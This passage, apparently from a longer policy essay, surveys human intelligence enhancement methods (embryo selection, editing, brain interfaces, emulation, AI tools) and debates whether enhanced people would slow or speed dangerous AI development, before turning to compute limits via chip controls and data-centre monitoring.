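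Small average gains have larger effects at the top of the scale. If a group's average rises by 5 points, almost three times as many of its people score above 145. But few people use IVF, and Gwern doubts that more than about 10% of Americans ever would. If a tenth of all babies gained the full 5 points, the number of people above 145 in that generation would rise by less than a fifth.

Those people would then have to grow up. One objection to Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* (2026) was that an enhanced newborn would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. Benson-Tilsen replied that 15 to 20 was possible, because the mathematician John von Neumann was making significant contributions at about 20. Von Neumann is an optimistic comparison for a child with 5 extra IQ points. A couple who started IVF today would have a child in late 2027 at the earliest, and that child would turn 15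 in 2042 and 25 in 2052.

A company that selected embryos for intelligence this year could not properly check its predictions until the children reached early adulthood in the 2040s. King's College London's *Charting child development using adult polygenic scores* followed more than 10,000 people from about age 2 to 26. Polygenic scores derived from adults predicted cognitive ability only slightly at age 2 but explained about 12% of the variance by early adulthood.

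### Repeated selection with lab-grown eggs and sperm

Embryo selection is limited by the number of eggs, and doctors cannot safely collect many more per cycle. If laboratories could turn skin or blood cells into eggs, a couple could choose among hundreds of embryos. With a polygenic score that explains 16% of the variance in intelligence, choosing the best of 500 embryos would gain about 13 IQ points. Gwern thought 15 to 30 points might be achievable in practice, but that would require better polygenic scores than today's.

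Larger gains would come from repeating the selection. *Iterated embryo selection* credits Shulman with first describing the idea in its current form, in 2009. A laboratory makes embryos, selects those with the best scores and turns their stem cells into new eggs and sperm. It combines these into new embryos and starts again. Nobody is born until the last round, so a dozen generations of selection might take a few years instead of a few centuries. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten would add at most 65 IQ points, and ten rounds at most 130.

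Benson-Tilsen reaches a similar scale by a different calculation. He takes a score that explains a little over 12% of the variance in IQ, rounds this down to one-ninth, and takes the square root to get a correlation of one-third. If a laboratory raised the score by ten standard deviations, IQ should rise by a third of that, about 3.3 standard deviations or 50 points. His preferred version selects among chromosomes as cells divide to form eggs or sperm, and he guesses that this could cost about $100,000 and take a few months once the underlying technique exists.

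This calculation assumes that effects keep adding up far outside the measured range. It also uses a correlation measured in unrelated people, so the family-level effects described above would reduce the gain. Even if the gain were a third smaller than predicted, it would still exceed 30 points, several times what ordinary selection offers.

Biology is the bigger obstacle. DNA in an egg or sperm carries chemical marks that determine which genes a developing embryo switches on, and a cell with an excellent genome but the wrong marks will not grow into a healthy child. Benson-Tilsen calls setting these marks correctly the main bottleneck. Scientists in Japan did this in mice in 2016, producing healthy pups from eggs grown entirely in the laboratory. Human work is further behind. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported that it had put the nuclei of human skin cells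 into donated eggs and induced them to discard half their chromosomes, as a natural egg does. About 9% of the resulting eggs, once fertilised, developed to the stage at which clinics implant embryos, and these had abnormal chromosomes. The team expected to need at least another decade before it could try the method in patients. The method also uses one donated egg for each new egg, so it would not supply hundreds of embryos per couple.

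Forecasts in this field deserve some caution. About ten years ago, Gwern estimated that selection among hundreds of embryos was more than five years away and that repeated selection was more than ten years away, possibly decades. Neither method has reached a clinic. Gwern also points to human cloning, which everyone expected soon after the first mammals were cloned but which, as far as anyone knows, has never happened.

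### Editing embryos

Editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, using tools such as CRISPR that cut or rewrite a chosen stretch. The gain would not depend on how many embryos a couple had. But thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, each only slightly, so a useful gain might take hundreds of edits. According to Gwern, editing did not scale beyond a few distinct changes, and every extra edit risks damaging the cell.

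Gene editing also requires more knowledge than selection does. A polygenic score often relies on a marker that sits near the variant that matters. The marker is good enough for selection because an embryo inherits the whole stretch of DNA together, but editing only the marker achieves nothing. For most of the relevant stretches, geneticists don't yet know which letter to change.

The only publicly confirmed births after embryo editing were in China, where the biophysicist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had tried to make twins resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison. In the United States, a clause that Congress has attached to its spending laws since 2015 stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Several American start-ups, including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, nevertheless announced in 2025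 that they would develop embryo editing against inherited disease. That same year, international societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Preventing a disease caused by one faulty gene takes only one edit, so success there would establish safety and a legal route long before embryo editing could raise IQ.

### Changing adult brains

Methods that enhance adults are the only biological ones that could work within a few years of their invention. Unlike methods applied to embryos, they would also let people choose for themselves whether to be enhanced.

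One reason to expect little from simple methods of raising intelligence is that if a small chemical change made brains cleverer without drawbacks, evolution would probably have made it already. Benson-Tilsen lists ways around this argument. Modern people can tolerate drawbacks that their ancestors couldn't, such as a brain that burns more energy, and engineers have materials that evolution lacked, such as metal wires. Even so, he dismisses stimulant drugs, brain training and better sleep as "weaksauce". They may restore a tired person's usual peak ability without raising it.

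Gene editing in adults would deliver IQ-raising variants to cells throughout the brain. The skull and blood-brain barrier make delivery difficult, and many of the relevant genes act in childhood and then switch off. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. He also considers signalling molecules that might reopen the learning periods of childhood, though he says he hasn't studied them enough to know whether the idea makes sense. A third method he discusses is transplanting more than a hundred million lab-grown neurons. This would require risky surgery, and the new cells might not connect usefully with the old ones.

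All of these methods share a problem with evidence. In *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification*, Benson-Tilsen says that a key challenge is finding any good reason to think a method raises general intelligence at all. People improve at IQ tests with practice, so a volunteer's higher score is weak evidence. Animals are a poor substitute because a drug that makes chimpanzees better at recalling digits might do nothing for a mathematician. Geneticists, by contrast, can compare the DNA and test results of huge numbers of living people before they change anything. Benson-Tilsen concludes that without an enormous programme, adult methods would take decades of experiments, each lasting months or years. But an adult trial that fails after a year loses only that year, and he concedes in *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a list of projects for a philanthropic fund, that genetic methods are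 harder to iterate on.

#### Brain interfaces

A brain-computer interface records signals from neurons through electrodes, and some can also send signals back. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, first implanted its 1,024-electrode device in a person in January 2024 and said in September 2025 that twelve people had one. All have severe paralysis and use the device to control computers. In 2023 a team at Stanford enabled a woman who had lost her speech to communicate at 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of ordinary conversation. In both cases, the implants restored abilities that most people already have.

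Faster connections to computers might add little, because people may think too slowly to use them. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second, although the senses take in about a billion. A fast typist, for example, enters 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Zheng and Meister find similar rates in tasks as different as memorising cards and playing video games. If thought itself is this slow, most of the capacity of a very fast interface would go unused, and a keyboard or a voice is already close to fast enough.

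Other neuroscientists, including Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, replied that the brain processes far more than 10 bits per second when it controls the body, for example to keep balance. Their correction to the general claim is fair, but it does little to help the case for enhancement, because research depends on the slow, deliberate thinking that Zheng and Meister measured.

Adding connections within the brain, while leaving its input and output alone, is a better way around their argument. About half of the human brain consists of long fibres that connect distant regions, compared with about a tenth in rodents, which suggests that these connections matter for intelligence. Benson-Tilsen proposes linking brain areas through electrodes and wires. He thinks a major effect would need more than a million connections, but implants at the time provided fewer than ten thousand, and electrodes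 killed more neurons than they recorded. Going from Neuralink's 1,024 connections to a million would take three tenfold increases. If each took three to five years, which is a guess, the hardware would be ready in 9 to 15 years, though nobody knows whether it would make anyone more intelligent.

Linking two people's brains might need only thousands of connections, so surgeons could try it sooner. Benson-Tilsen thinks this makes it worth trying, but he isn't sure that two connected people would be much better at philosophy than two people talking.

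### Copying a brain into a computer

Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured brain emulation, or uploading, as a way to gain time. Researchers would scan a brain in enough detail to see every connection, turn the images into a wiring diagram that includes each cell's properties, and simulate the result on a computer. The copy would start with an adult's knowledge, so it would need no childhood, and it might run faster than a living person.

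Brain mapping has advanced quickly from a small base. In 2024 a large collaboration published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Another team that year mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex containing some 57,000 cells and 150 million connections, and the images filled 1.4 petabytes. A whole human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample, so images of it at the same resolution would fill well over a zettabyte (a billion terabytes).

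Emulating a brain requires knowing how its neurons behave as well as how they are connected. Benson-Tilsen says that scientists partly understand what neurons do within a second, but know little about changes that take longer than about five seconds, which learning and sustained thought require. Errors in modelling these slower changes might appear only after the emulation had run for some time. He also expects the evolutionarily older parts of the brain, which underlie much of what people value, to be harder to model than the cortex. An emulation could therefore be intelligent before it had recognisably humane values.

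Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that brain research might lead to AGI before it achieves its own goal. This warning applies to every stage of the work before the last. Benson-Tilsen shares the worry and adds that such an AI, unlike a human brain, would not have to fit inside a skull.

There is little forecasting evidence about when brain emulation might arrive. In the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's survey, one reader cited a prediction market that gave it a 48% chance by 2039. Another replied that such markets are weak evidence for anything more than a year away, because traders have strong incentives to bet on questions that pay out sooner.

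### AI tools as enhancement

A good AI assistant lets people solve problems they couldn't solve alone, without waiting for surgery or for genetically enhanced children to grow up. In that sense, AI tools are by far the fastest method. Even half the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would be a larger change in output than any genetic method is expected to produce.

People lose this gain, however, when they lose access to the AI assistant. Without it they are as capable as before, or less so if they have stopped practising. More important for a delay, if developers hold AI at a chosen level, people keep the help that existing systems provide, but that help grows only as they learn to use those systems better. If developers let AI keep improving, the gain can keep growing, but the tools that help safety researchers also help the people building the next model.

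Benson-Tilsen groups software with older aids to thought, such as printing, mathematical proof and the customs of a good research group. These aids have done more for human knowledge than any drug, but he thinks they can only help so much because nobody can see or fully describe what a good thinker does, so nobody can copy it reliably. He does not count language models as strong enhancement.

AI might also speed up the biological work. A reader of *New cause area* suggested making a safe, aligned AI first, then using it to develop enhancement far faster than people could. That would probably work, but people who want enhancement in order to solve alignment need it before an aligned AI exists. Weaker AI could still help with narrower jobs, such as designing stem-cell experiments. The time saved would be limited, because cells and children would still need time to grow.

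### Whether enhancement comes too late

Benson-Tilsen thinks laboratories could plausibly develop strong genetic enhancement within 5 to 10 years, given about $200 million to $1 billion in funding. They would combine lab-grown eggs and sperm with repeated editing, repeated selection or the selection of whole chromosomes. With another year for IVF and pregnancy and 15 to 20 years for the children to grow up, the first enhanced researchers would arrive in 21 to 31 years, between about 2047 and 2057. There would be few of them, because he expects slow uptake at first and trouble with regulators.

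A critic in the same online discussion put the figure at about 50 years. On this view, one lightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood in good health before anyone risked larger changes, and only the second generation would gain even 20 to 30 points. The critic, who had not studied the technology, called this a wild guess. But the disagreement is mostly about caution and only partly about laboratory work, and the critic has a point about caution. Benson-Tilsen argues that end-to-end human trials are probably unnecessary, because billions of natural genomes already show what the variants do and scientists can test the stem-cell techniques on animals. Natural genomes are good evidence about children within the normal range, but weaker evidence about a child whose score is ten standard deviations above average, and they provide no evidence about the safety of lab-made eggs. Some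 parents might accept that risk, but regulators probably would not until they had seen modified children grow into healthy adults.

Both figures are far beyond the forecasts of 2027 or 2028 for AI that can take over AI research. Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic enhancement is almost useless as a direct remedy if AGI arrives within 15 years, but he offers two answers to this objection.

The first is that nobody should be so sure AGI is coming soon. He thinks confidence above 80% in AGI within 15 years is unjustified. In early 2026 he argued that current systems owe most of their skill to the human writing they learned from, that they still need far more examples than people do to learn something new, and that the most important research isn't limited by coding. METR's findings on the pace of progress at Anthropic, published months later, weaken the claim about coding but don't refute it,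 because nobody has yet shown AI running a whole research programme without people.

His second answer is that speeding up a slow remedy has value even if it will probably be too late. Suppose dangerous AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already, and enhancement would remove the danger in 50 years. Doing so in 40 years instead helps only if dangerous AI would have arrived in the decade between. The chance of that is 0.9<sup>40</sup> − 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 1%. With an annual chance of 5%, it is about 5%. Reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a great deal of money.

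The calculation is correct, but its result depends heavily on the annual chance of AI arriving. At 30% a year, the probability that AI hasn't arrived after 40 years is less than one in a million, so there is almost nothing left to gain. Someone who believes the 2027 forecasts should put very little weight on this argument, unless they also expect a long restriction on AI to lower the annual chance. Benson-Tilsen also puts a pause first and treats enhancement as a way to use the time it provides.

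Reducing children's exposure to lead is a cheaper way to raise intelligence and needs no new science. A commenter on *New cause area* claimed that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that campaigns against lead paint, can raise IQ for less than $1 per point. Benson-Tilsen called this a fantastic intervention if true, but noted that it can't be repeated once the lead is gone. It protects children's existing potential and would do little to produce people more intelligent than today's most intelligent people. The benefits also take a childhood to appear.

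The table counts years from late 2026 and leaves out the time an enhanced person would need to become expert in AI.

| Method | Possible gain | Years until an enhanced person could do research | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 5 to 10 embryos | About 3 to 7 IQ points, less after IVF losses | 16 to 26 | Small gain, few users |
| Best of hundreds of embryos | About 13 points with a 16% score | More than 20 | Lab-grown human eggs |
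| Repeated embryo selection | Perhaps 30 to 50 points or more | 21 to 31 if well funded; about 50 on the cautious view | Healthy lab-grown eggs and sperm, proof of safety |
| Embryo editing | Tiny per edit, large only with hundreds | Similar to repeated selection | Unknown causal variants, damage to cells, law |
| Adult gene editing | At most 30 to 45 points | Unknown, probably decades | Delivery to the brain |
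| Brain interfaces | Unknown | Unknown; perhaps 9 to 15 for the hardware | Too few connections, damage to neurons |
| Brain emulation | Mainly speed | Unknown | Slow processes in neurons; partial success helps AI |
| AI tools | Large for some tasks | None | Grows only as AI improves |

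## Whether more intelligent people would slow AI or speed it up

If enhanced people worked on AI, they would improve it faster, but AI would also have to become better before it could replace them. An example with invented numbers shows how these two effects compare.

### A break-even example

Suppose AI must become 100 times better at research to match the people who now do it, and that its ability doubles every year. It then needs 6.6 doublings, which take 6.6 years. Suppose also that enhanced researchers make this progress 25% faster, so AI manages 1.25 doublings a year, but that they are *k* times harder to match. The wait becomes

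log<sub>2</sub>(100 × *k*) / 1.25 years

If *k* is 2, AI needs a 200-fold improvement to match the enhanced researchers. That takes 6.1 years, about six months less than it would have taken to match ordinary ones. If *k* is 5, it takes 7.2 years, about six months more. The two effects cancel when *k* is 100<sup>0.25</sup>, or about 3.2.

The break-even point depends on how far behind AI is when the enhancement takes effect and how much faster progress becomes. This table gives the rise in the standard that would leave the date unchanged:

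| How much AI must improve | Progress 10% faster | 25% faster | 50% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 100-fold | 1.6-fold | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 2-fold | 5.6-fold | 32-fold |

A 3.2-fold rise is unlikely from a method that speeds up progress by only 25%. In Greenblatt's formula, researchers who are 50% more productive would produce that speed-up. If they are also 50% harder to match, *k* is only 1.5, and AI catches up with them about ten months sooner. By the same formula, enhancement can delay the date only if AI is already within about a factor of six of human researchers.

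The example also favors enhancement, because AI could start an intelligence explosion without matching enhanced people. AI only as good as today's researchers could do most of the research if huge numbers of copies ran at once. With enhanced people working on it, that AI would arrive after 5.3 years, 16 months sooner than without them.

All this assumes that enhanced people would work on AI much as capable people do now. They might instead make it safe, persuade others to stop building it, or refuse to build it themselves.

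### Why enhancement might help

Benson-Tilsen, the advocate of genetic enhancement, has argued both sides of whether enhancement would make AGI less dangerous, which is a different question from whether it would delay AGI. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he argued that it would make AGI less dangerous. HIA stands for human intelligence amplification and X-risk for existential risk, here the risk that AGI kills everyone. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he collected every reason he could think of for the opposite view. He doesn't believe many of those reasons as he presents them, but says some give him real pause. Both essays are mainly about gains of 30 to 50 IQ points.

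People who want AGI usually promise cures, longer lives, cheap housing and plentiful energy. Benson-Tilsen argues that if millions of exceptionally able people were already providing these, there would be less reason to risk building AGI, and developers would find the risk harder to justify in public. A richer society could also spend more on monitoring AI developers and negotiating treaties. He also suspects that some bright children end up building AI because school stifled them or their classmates bullied them, but he doesn't know how common this is and says it could be 4% or 40%.

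Abundance would weaken the public case for AGI, but not the rivalry that Vinge stressed. A state whose rival had a generation of brilliant scientists might want AGI more. Wealth also pays for chips and researchers, and the two largest economies, the United States and China, have so far led AI development.

Benson-Tilsen's more interesting argument is that good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. He thinks an AI that wreaks havoc is likewise much easier to make than one that benefits people. People trying to build AGI can learn by trial and error, because an attempt that falls short of AGI kills nobody. Those trying to make it safe may get only one chance, so they depend on theory and foresight. More intelligence should therefore help them more than it helps the builders.

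How much this favours enhancement depends on how many new ideas AGI still requires. If current methods need only more chips and engineering, more intelligent people would add little to the danger and would help much more in addressing it. If AGI needs new theory, they would help to supply that too. Benson-Tilsen leans towards the second view, which is why he thinks there may be time for enhancement. His argument is therefore strongest if AGI is close, but enhanced people would then arrive too late.

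He also expects more intelligent AI researchers to see the danger and stop. Most leaders of AI research don't want everyone to die, he says, and the better people understand a threat, the harder it is to ignore. For example, someone who understands exponential growth is afraid after the first thousand cases of a pandemic, and someone who knows how a virus spreads recoils from a used needle even though the virus is invisible. He thinks researchers who carried on anyway would find it harder to dismiss warnings from a large group of people who were clearly smarter than them and knew more about AI.

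A reader of the second essay objected that very few of today's most intelligent people behave this way. The reader estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, yet almost none are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Ten years ago, one could say that they had never thought about it, but that is no longer plausible. Allowing for lower average scores outside rich countries cut the estimate to between about 6 and 7.5 million, which doesn't affect the argument. The reader concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with the ability to see which problems matter most, and that more of it might create harder problems.

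One reply was that good strategic judgement requires both high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. A higher IQ would help people with those traits achieve much more, but it would be an inefficient substitute for the traits themselves. On this view, enhancement has some value, but intelligence alone doesn't make people act on the danger.

The objection is still weaker than it seems, because almost nobody at any level of intelligence works on AI risk. The argument depends on whether high intelligence makes people more likely to work on safety than to build AI, and neither side has figures on that. But AI companies employ many very intelligent people, so anyone who expects even more intelligent people to refuse such jobs needs to explain why they would act differently.

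### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument starts from the premise that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were the safest, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk. He says that this isn't a proof.

The argument applies a test that *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes for exposing status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. The paper cites a survey of California electricity customers, some with a reliable supply and some without. When researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability, about 60% of each group preferred what they already had, and only about 6% chose what the other group had.

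The test is to ask people who object that increasing some quantity would be bad overall whether decreasing it would also be bad. If they say yes, they are claiming that the present value is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Very few possible values are local optima, so they should explain why they think this is one. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord suspect bias.

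Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to answer this challenge. Evolution might already have brought intelligence to its best level, but people evolved to survive on the savanna, not to live in the modern world. The change might cost too much, as converting the United States to metric units might, but such costs come once and the benefits last. Enhancement might be too risky, but it could also help people deal with pandemics and with threats they don't yet understand. People might owe nothing to those who would exist only because of enhancement, but more capable doctors and scientists would also benefit people already alive.

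They add a thought experiment for anyone still unconvinced. A chemical in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and everyone takes a gene therapy that exactly offsets the damage. Years later the chemical disappears, so people will become more intelligent than they were originally. Hardly anyone would want to poison the water again to prevent this, yet letting it happen has the same result as enhancing a population that was never poisoned.

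This argument is persuasive as a defence of enhancement in general, but it helps much less with the case for delaying AI. The reversal test works only against people who think that a change in either direction would be bad. It doesn't refute someone who says that more intelligent people would build AI sooner, because that person can agree that less intelligent people would build it later and needn't claim that the present level is special. The test does bear on Benson-Tilsen's broader question about danger, but even there some people would reject his first line, because a less intelligent humanity might never manage to build AGI.

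The answer about transition costs is also weaker for AI than for school curricula or tax codes. Benson-Tilsen points out in his second essay that existing institutions have adapted to people as they are. Conflict over enhancement could distract governments from AI or set them against each other. If AGI arrived during that upheaval, temporary disruption could have permanent effects.

Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. A gain of 50 IQ points is a very large change. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) argues that the test applies to fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord think, and that opponents of enhancement can meet the burden of proof in a way the two overlooked.

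### Why enhancement might speed up dangerous research

Benson-Tilsen's case against enhancement starts from the observation that enhancement would help some activities more than others. He divides AI research into theoretical work, which needs difficult ideas but little equipment, and large projects, which apply enormous amounts of money and compute to proven ideas.

Theoretical research would gain most from extra talent because its main obstacle is the difficulty of the ideas. It may also attract very intelligent people, who often like ambitious technical puzzles they can work on alone. This is worrying because governments would struggle to regulate such research. A theorist needs only an ordinary computer and people to talk to, and even defining which ideas a law should forbid is hard.

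Large projects would gain less directly, but they have money and prestige, so they could recruit enhanced people. Benson-Tilsen notes that many people have joined these projects in recent years despite loud warnings about AI. Enhanced children who grew up aware of both the warnings and the salaries might well make the same choice. The prospect of enhancement could also speed up AI before any enhanced child had grown up, if today's developers hurried to finish before more capable people replaced or stopped them. States might hurry too if a rival was enhancing its people without sharing the method.

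Regulation would gain least from greater intelligence, because it depends on explaining the danger, giving people time to accept it and getting politicians to attend to it. Intelligence wouldn't speed these up much, and most people alive today would never receive strong enhancement. To use invented numbers again, if a line of research and the law to control it would each take three years, and enhancement made research 25% faster and lawmaking 5% faster, the research would take 2.4 years and the law almost 2.9. Benson-Tilsen thinks the consequences could be abrupt, because once researchers can reliably evade regulators, small further gains no longer matter. He compares this with tax evasion and media piracy.

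Alignment research might also benefit less than AI development from extra talent. People who build AI can test many ideas in parallel, quickly see which ones work and combine them. In alignment, the most important problems may appear only in systems that don't exist yet, and progress often means learning why a whole class of solutions fails. Each researcher has to absorb those lessons before starting, so doubling the number of researchers may not double the pace. And if alignment research was already on course to finish too late, speeding up both fields equally would only bring that failure sooner.

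The growth formula from earlier supports part of this case, but it also supports an argument against it. Researchers who are 50% more productive speed up a project that depends heavily on chips by 25%, but they could speed up a field that needs only thought by as much as 50%. This is a drawback when the field is AI theory, but much alignment research is theory too. Alignment could therefore gain up to twice as much as the large chip-dependent projects, which Benson-Tilsen considers the most likely to set off an intelligence explosion at any given time. Whether it gains more depends on how much the lack of quick feedback holds it back. Nobody knows how much that is, and it may change as AI systems become more like the ones that alignment researchers worry about.

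His argument about regulation is also stronger for theoretical research than for large projects. A government that wants to stop a large project can look for data centres, chips and power lines, and it doesn't need to be cleverer than the people running the project. Political will therefore matters more than intelligence if most of the danger comes from large projects, though enhancement could leave regulators far behind if the danger comes mostly from new ideas.

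### Sooner, but in abler hands

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom accepted that enhancing human intelligence would probably bring machine superintelligence sooner. He still thought enhancement would do more good than harm, because more competent people would manage the transition.

He asks readers to imagine something that speeds up everything by the same amount. Nothing important would change, because events would happen in the same order and with the same preparation, only earlier. An earlier date is therefore not bad in itself, and the question is whether enhancement speeds up preparation more than it speeds up the danger.

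Bostrom also distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, adds up for as long as people are exposed to it. A step risk comes from going through a transition, and going faster doesn't reduce it in proportion, just as running through a minefield at twice the speed doesn't halve the danger. He treats the arrival of superintelligence mainly as a step risk. If he is right, how well people handle it matters more than when it happens, and an earlier arrival would have the advantage of reducing exposure to asteroids and wars.

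This is a good reason not to judge enhancement by the date alone. But many of the preparations people want from a delay depend on how much calendar time passes. Elections come every few years regardless of how intelligent voters are, and treaties take time partly because governments need to build trust. In the break-even example, today's level of research ability arrives 16 months early, and these preparations would lose all 16 months.

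Enhanced children could join AI teams in their twenties, but the people who run companies and governments are usually decades older. For a generation, enhanced people could be building AI for leaders who were not enhanced. This also weakens Bostrom's argument, which would work better for a method that enhanced adults.

### Ability without moral improvement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu share Benson-Tilsen's premise that harming is easier than helping, but they use it to argue that more intelligence could be dangerous. They write in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) that most drivers could kill several people on any day by ploughing into a crowd, while few ever have the chance to save as many. A life depends on many conditions, and removing one can end it, while preserving it requires keeping nearly all of them in place.

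Persson and Savulescu add that science allows ever smaller groups to do ever greater harm, with AI, biological weapons and nanotechnology among the possible means. In a population of billions, a few people will want to use them. If cognitive enhancement speeds up science, it therefore makes things worse in one respect, until people also find ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. Persson and Savulescu want research into biological ways of doing this, which they call moral bioenhancement.

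Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, denied Persson and Savulescu's premise that it is easier to kill many people than to save them. In December 2009, a passenger named Jasper Schuringa helped overpower a man who was trying to blow up an airliner carrying 290 people, probably saving them all within minutes. Vaccines also save millions of people. Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument, because Schuringa could save those people only because someone else had put them in danger, and such opportunities are rare.

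Harris is more convincing about the consequences. He took Persson and Savulescu to be asking for a pause in cognitive enhancement, and objected that people would die of causes that faster science could have prevented. Persson and Savulescu replied that they had never asked for a pause and that faster science might be necessary to discover moral enhancement in time. Among other critics, Fenton argued in *The perils of failing to enhance* that the scientific progress Persson and Savulescu feared could make great moral enhancement possible, and Gordon and Ragonese argued in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that delaying cognitive enhancement would hold back moral enhancement. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) questions whether the two can be separated, since thinking well already requires certain moral goods.

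The argument about a wicked minority is only partly convincing when applied to AI. Hardly anyone who builds advanced AI wants to kill people, and for now building it takes more money and chips than a small group could obtain. A more likely danger is that capable, well-meaning people make a mistake while hurrying to beat a rival. Greater altruism might make them more willing to stop, but it wouldn't correct a technical error. Harris's point that incompetence can be as deadly as malice, and that cognitive enhancement might reduce incompetence, fits AI better.

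Benson-Tilsen describes a version of the worry in which nobody has bad intentions. A three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength and self-control would do little harm, but one who gained only the strength would be a disaster. Enhancement might similarly make humanity more intelligent without making it wiser, because scientists can increase only what they can measure, and they have IQ tests but nothing comparable for wisdom. Moral bioenhancement is no quick solution, since Persson and Savulescu admit that it isn't imminent and may take too long to find.

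### A few enhanced people or everyone

The question of who would be enhanced came up directly in 2026. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group's scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, set out this proposal and briefly sketched a longer pause as an alternative. In an online discussion of the scenario, a reader asked why that sketch left out human enhancement.

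Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, answered that enhancement was only one of several ways to prepare the world for superintelligence, and that it could backfire. He asked what would happen if "the superbabies just race as fast as possible to ASI" (artificial superintelligence) and get there sooner because they are smarter. He also imagined a million people, driven slightly insane by unsafe brain implants, all trying to build superintelligence in their basements.

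The critic replied that if everyone's IQ were 45 points (three standard deviations) lower, people would probably never notice the danger of superintelligence, even if they somehow managed to build it. With IQs 45 points higher, they would probably have options that nobody can think of today. The critic thought some enhanced people might still want to race, but most would want to stop them. The critic compared building superintelligence now to making an irreversible decision while drunk or tired.

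Kokotajlo then realised that he had pictured a small group of geniuses, while the critic was thinking of nearly everyone. Raising everyone's IQ by 45 points would be an enormous change, since half of humanity would then score above 145. But Kokotajlo thought this almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely even within 60, because most people would probably wait until the first enhanced children had grown up before choosing enhancement for their own. He also doubted that a smaller rise would make people more cautious, since high intelligence and working to build superintelligence seem to be correlated today.

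Both of them could be right, because several of the arguments give different answers for a small group and a whole population:

| Argument | A few thousand enhanced people | Most people enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance weakens the motive for AGI | Little effect | Could work, after decades |
| Safe outcomes need more ideas | Helps if they choose alignment | Helps, but AI builders gain too |
| Abler people see the danger | Their warnings may persuade others | The public can judge for itself |
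| Theoretical AI research speeds up | Yes | Yes, and more |
| Money draws talent to large projects | Developers could hire many of them | Harder to hire a decisive share |
| Regulation falls behind | Likely | Less likely, since regulators gain too |
| A reckless or malicious few do great harm | Depends on who they are | More people have the ability |

The effect also depends on the size of the gain in intelligence. Benson-Tilsen suggests that alignment benefits most from a few extremely able people, while AI development can also use many people who are somewhat more able than average. If so, the small gains from ordinary embryo selection would help AI development more than alignment, even if everyone had access to it.

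Benson-Tilsen assumes that anyone could use enhancement, partly because he thinks it would be wrong and impractical to reserve it for people with good intentions. But he expects enhancement to be expensive at first, with equal access only in the medium term. The first users might also be unusually willing to take risks, since they would have ignored the reasons for caution. Enhancement would therefore be most likely to speed up AI in its early stage, and only later might a more intelligent public restrain AI.

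A restriction on AI already in force would reduce this problem, because enhanced people could not simply join a large AI project. Benson-Tilsen attributes a plan of this kind to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AGI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky's main hope for enhancement is that very intelligent people would solve alignment during an unstable delay in AGI development. But if the restriction covered only chips and data centres, enhanced people could still look for ways to build AGI with less compute. The more successful the enhancement, the more the restriction would have to limit research as well as hardware.

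## Limiting computing power and research by law or treaty

AI progress depends on computing power, skilled people and ideas. Most plans to restrict it start with computing power, because chips, unlike ideas, are things governments can count.

### Why chips are the usual point of control

Only a few companies design chips for large-scale AI, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China. Few factories can make them, notably those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to the AI Futures Project's scenario, notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that all of these companies are in the United States, China or places under their strong influence. The two governments could order the factories to sell only to licensed buyers and send inspectors to check that they comply.

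Large data centres are also hard to hide, because the biggest use as much electricity as a power plant produces. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 large sites in North America, Europe and Asia. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* describes how the research group estimates each site's power, compute and cost from satellite images, permits and knowledge of how companies build them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and in Memphis, with their owners' announcements. The images didn't always match the announcements, so an inspector who relied only on company statements and permits would get some things wrong.

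A satellite can show a building and its power supply, but not what the chips inside are computing. Governments would also have to find the chips that companies have already sold. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find about 98.5% of those using customer records and similar evidence.

### A treaty to halt development

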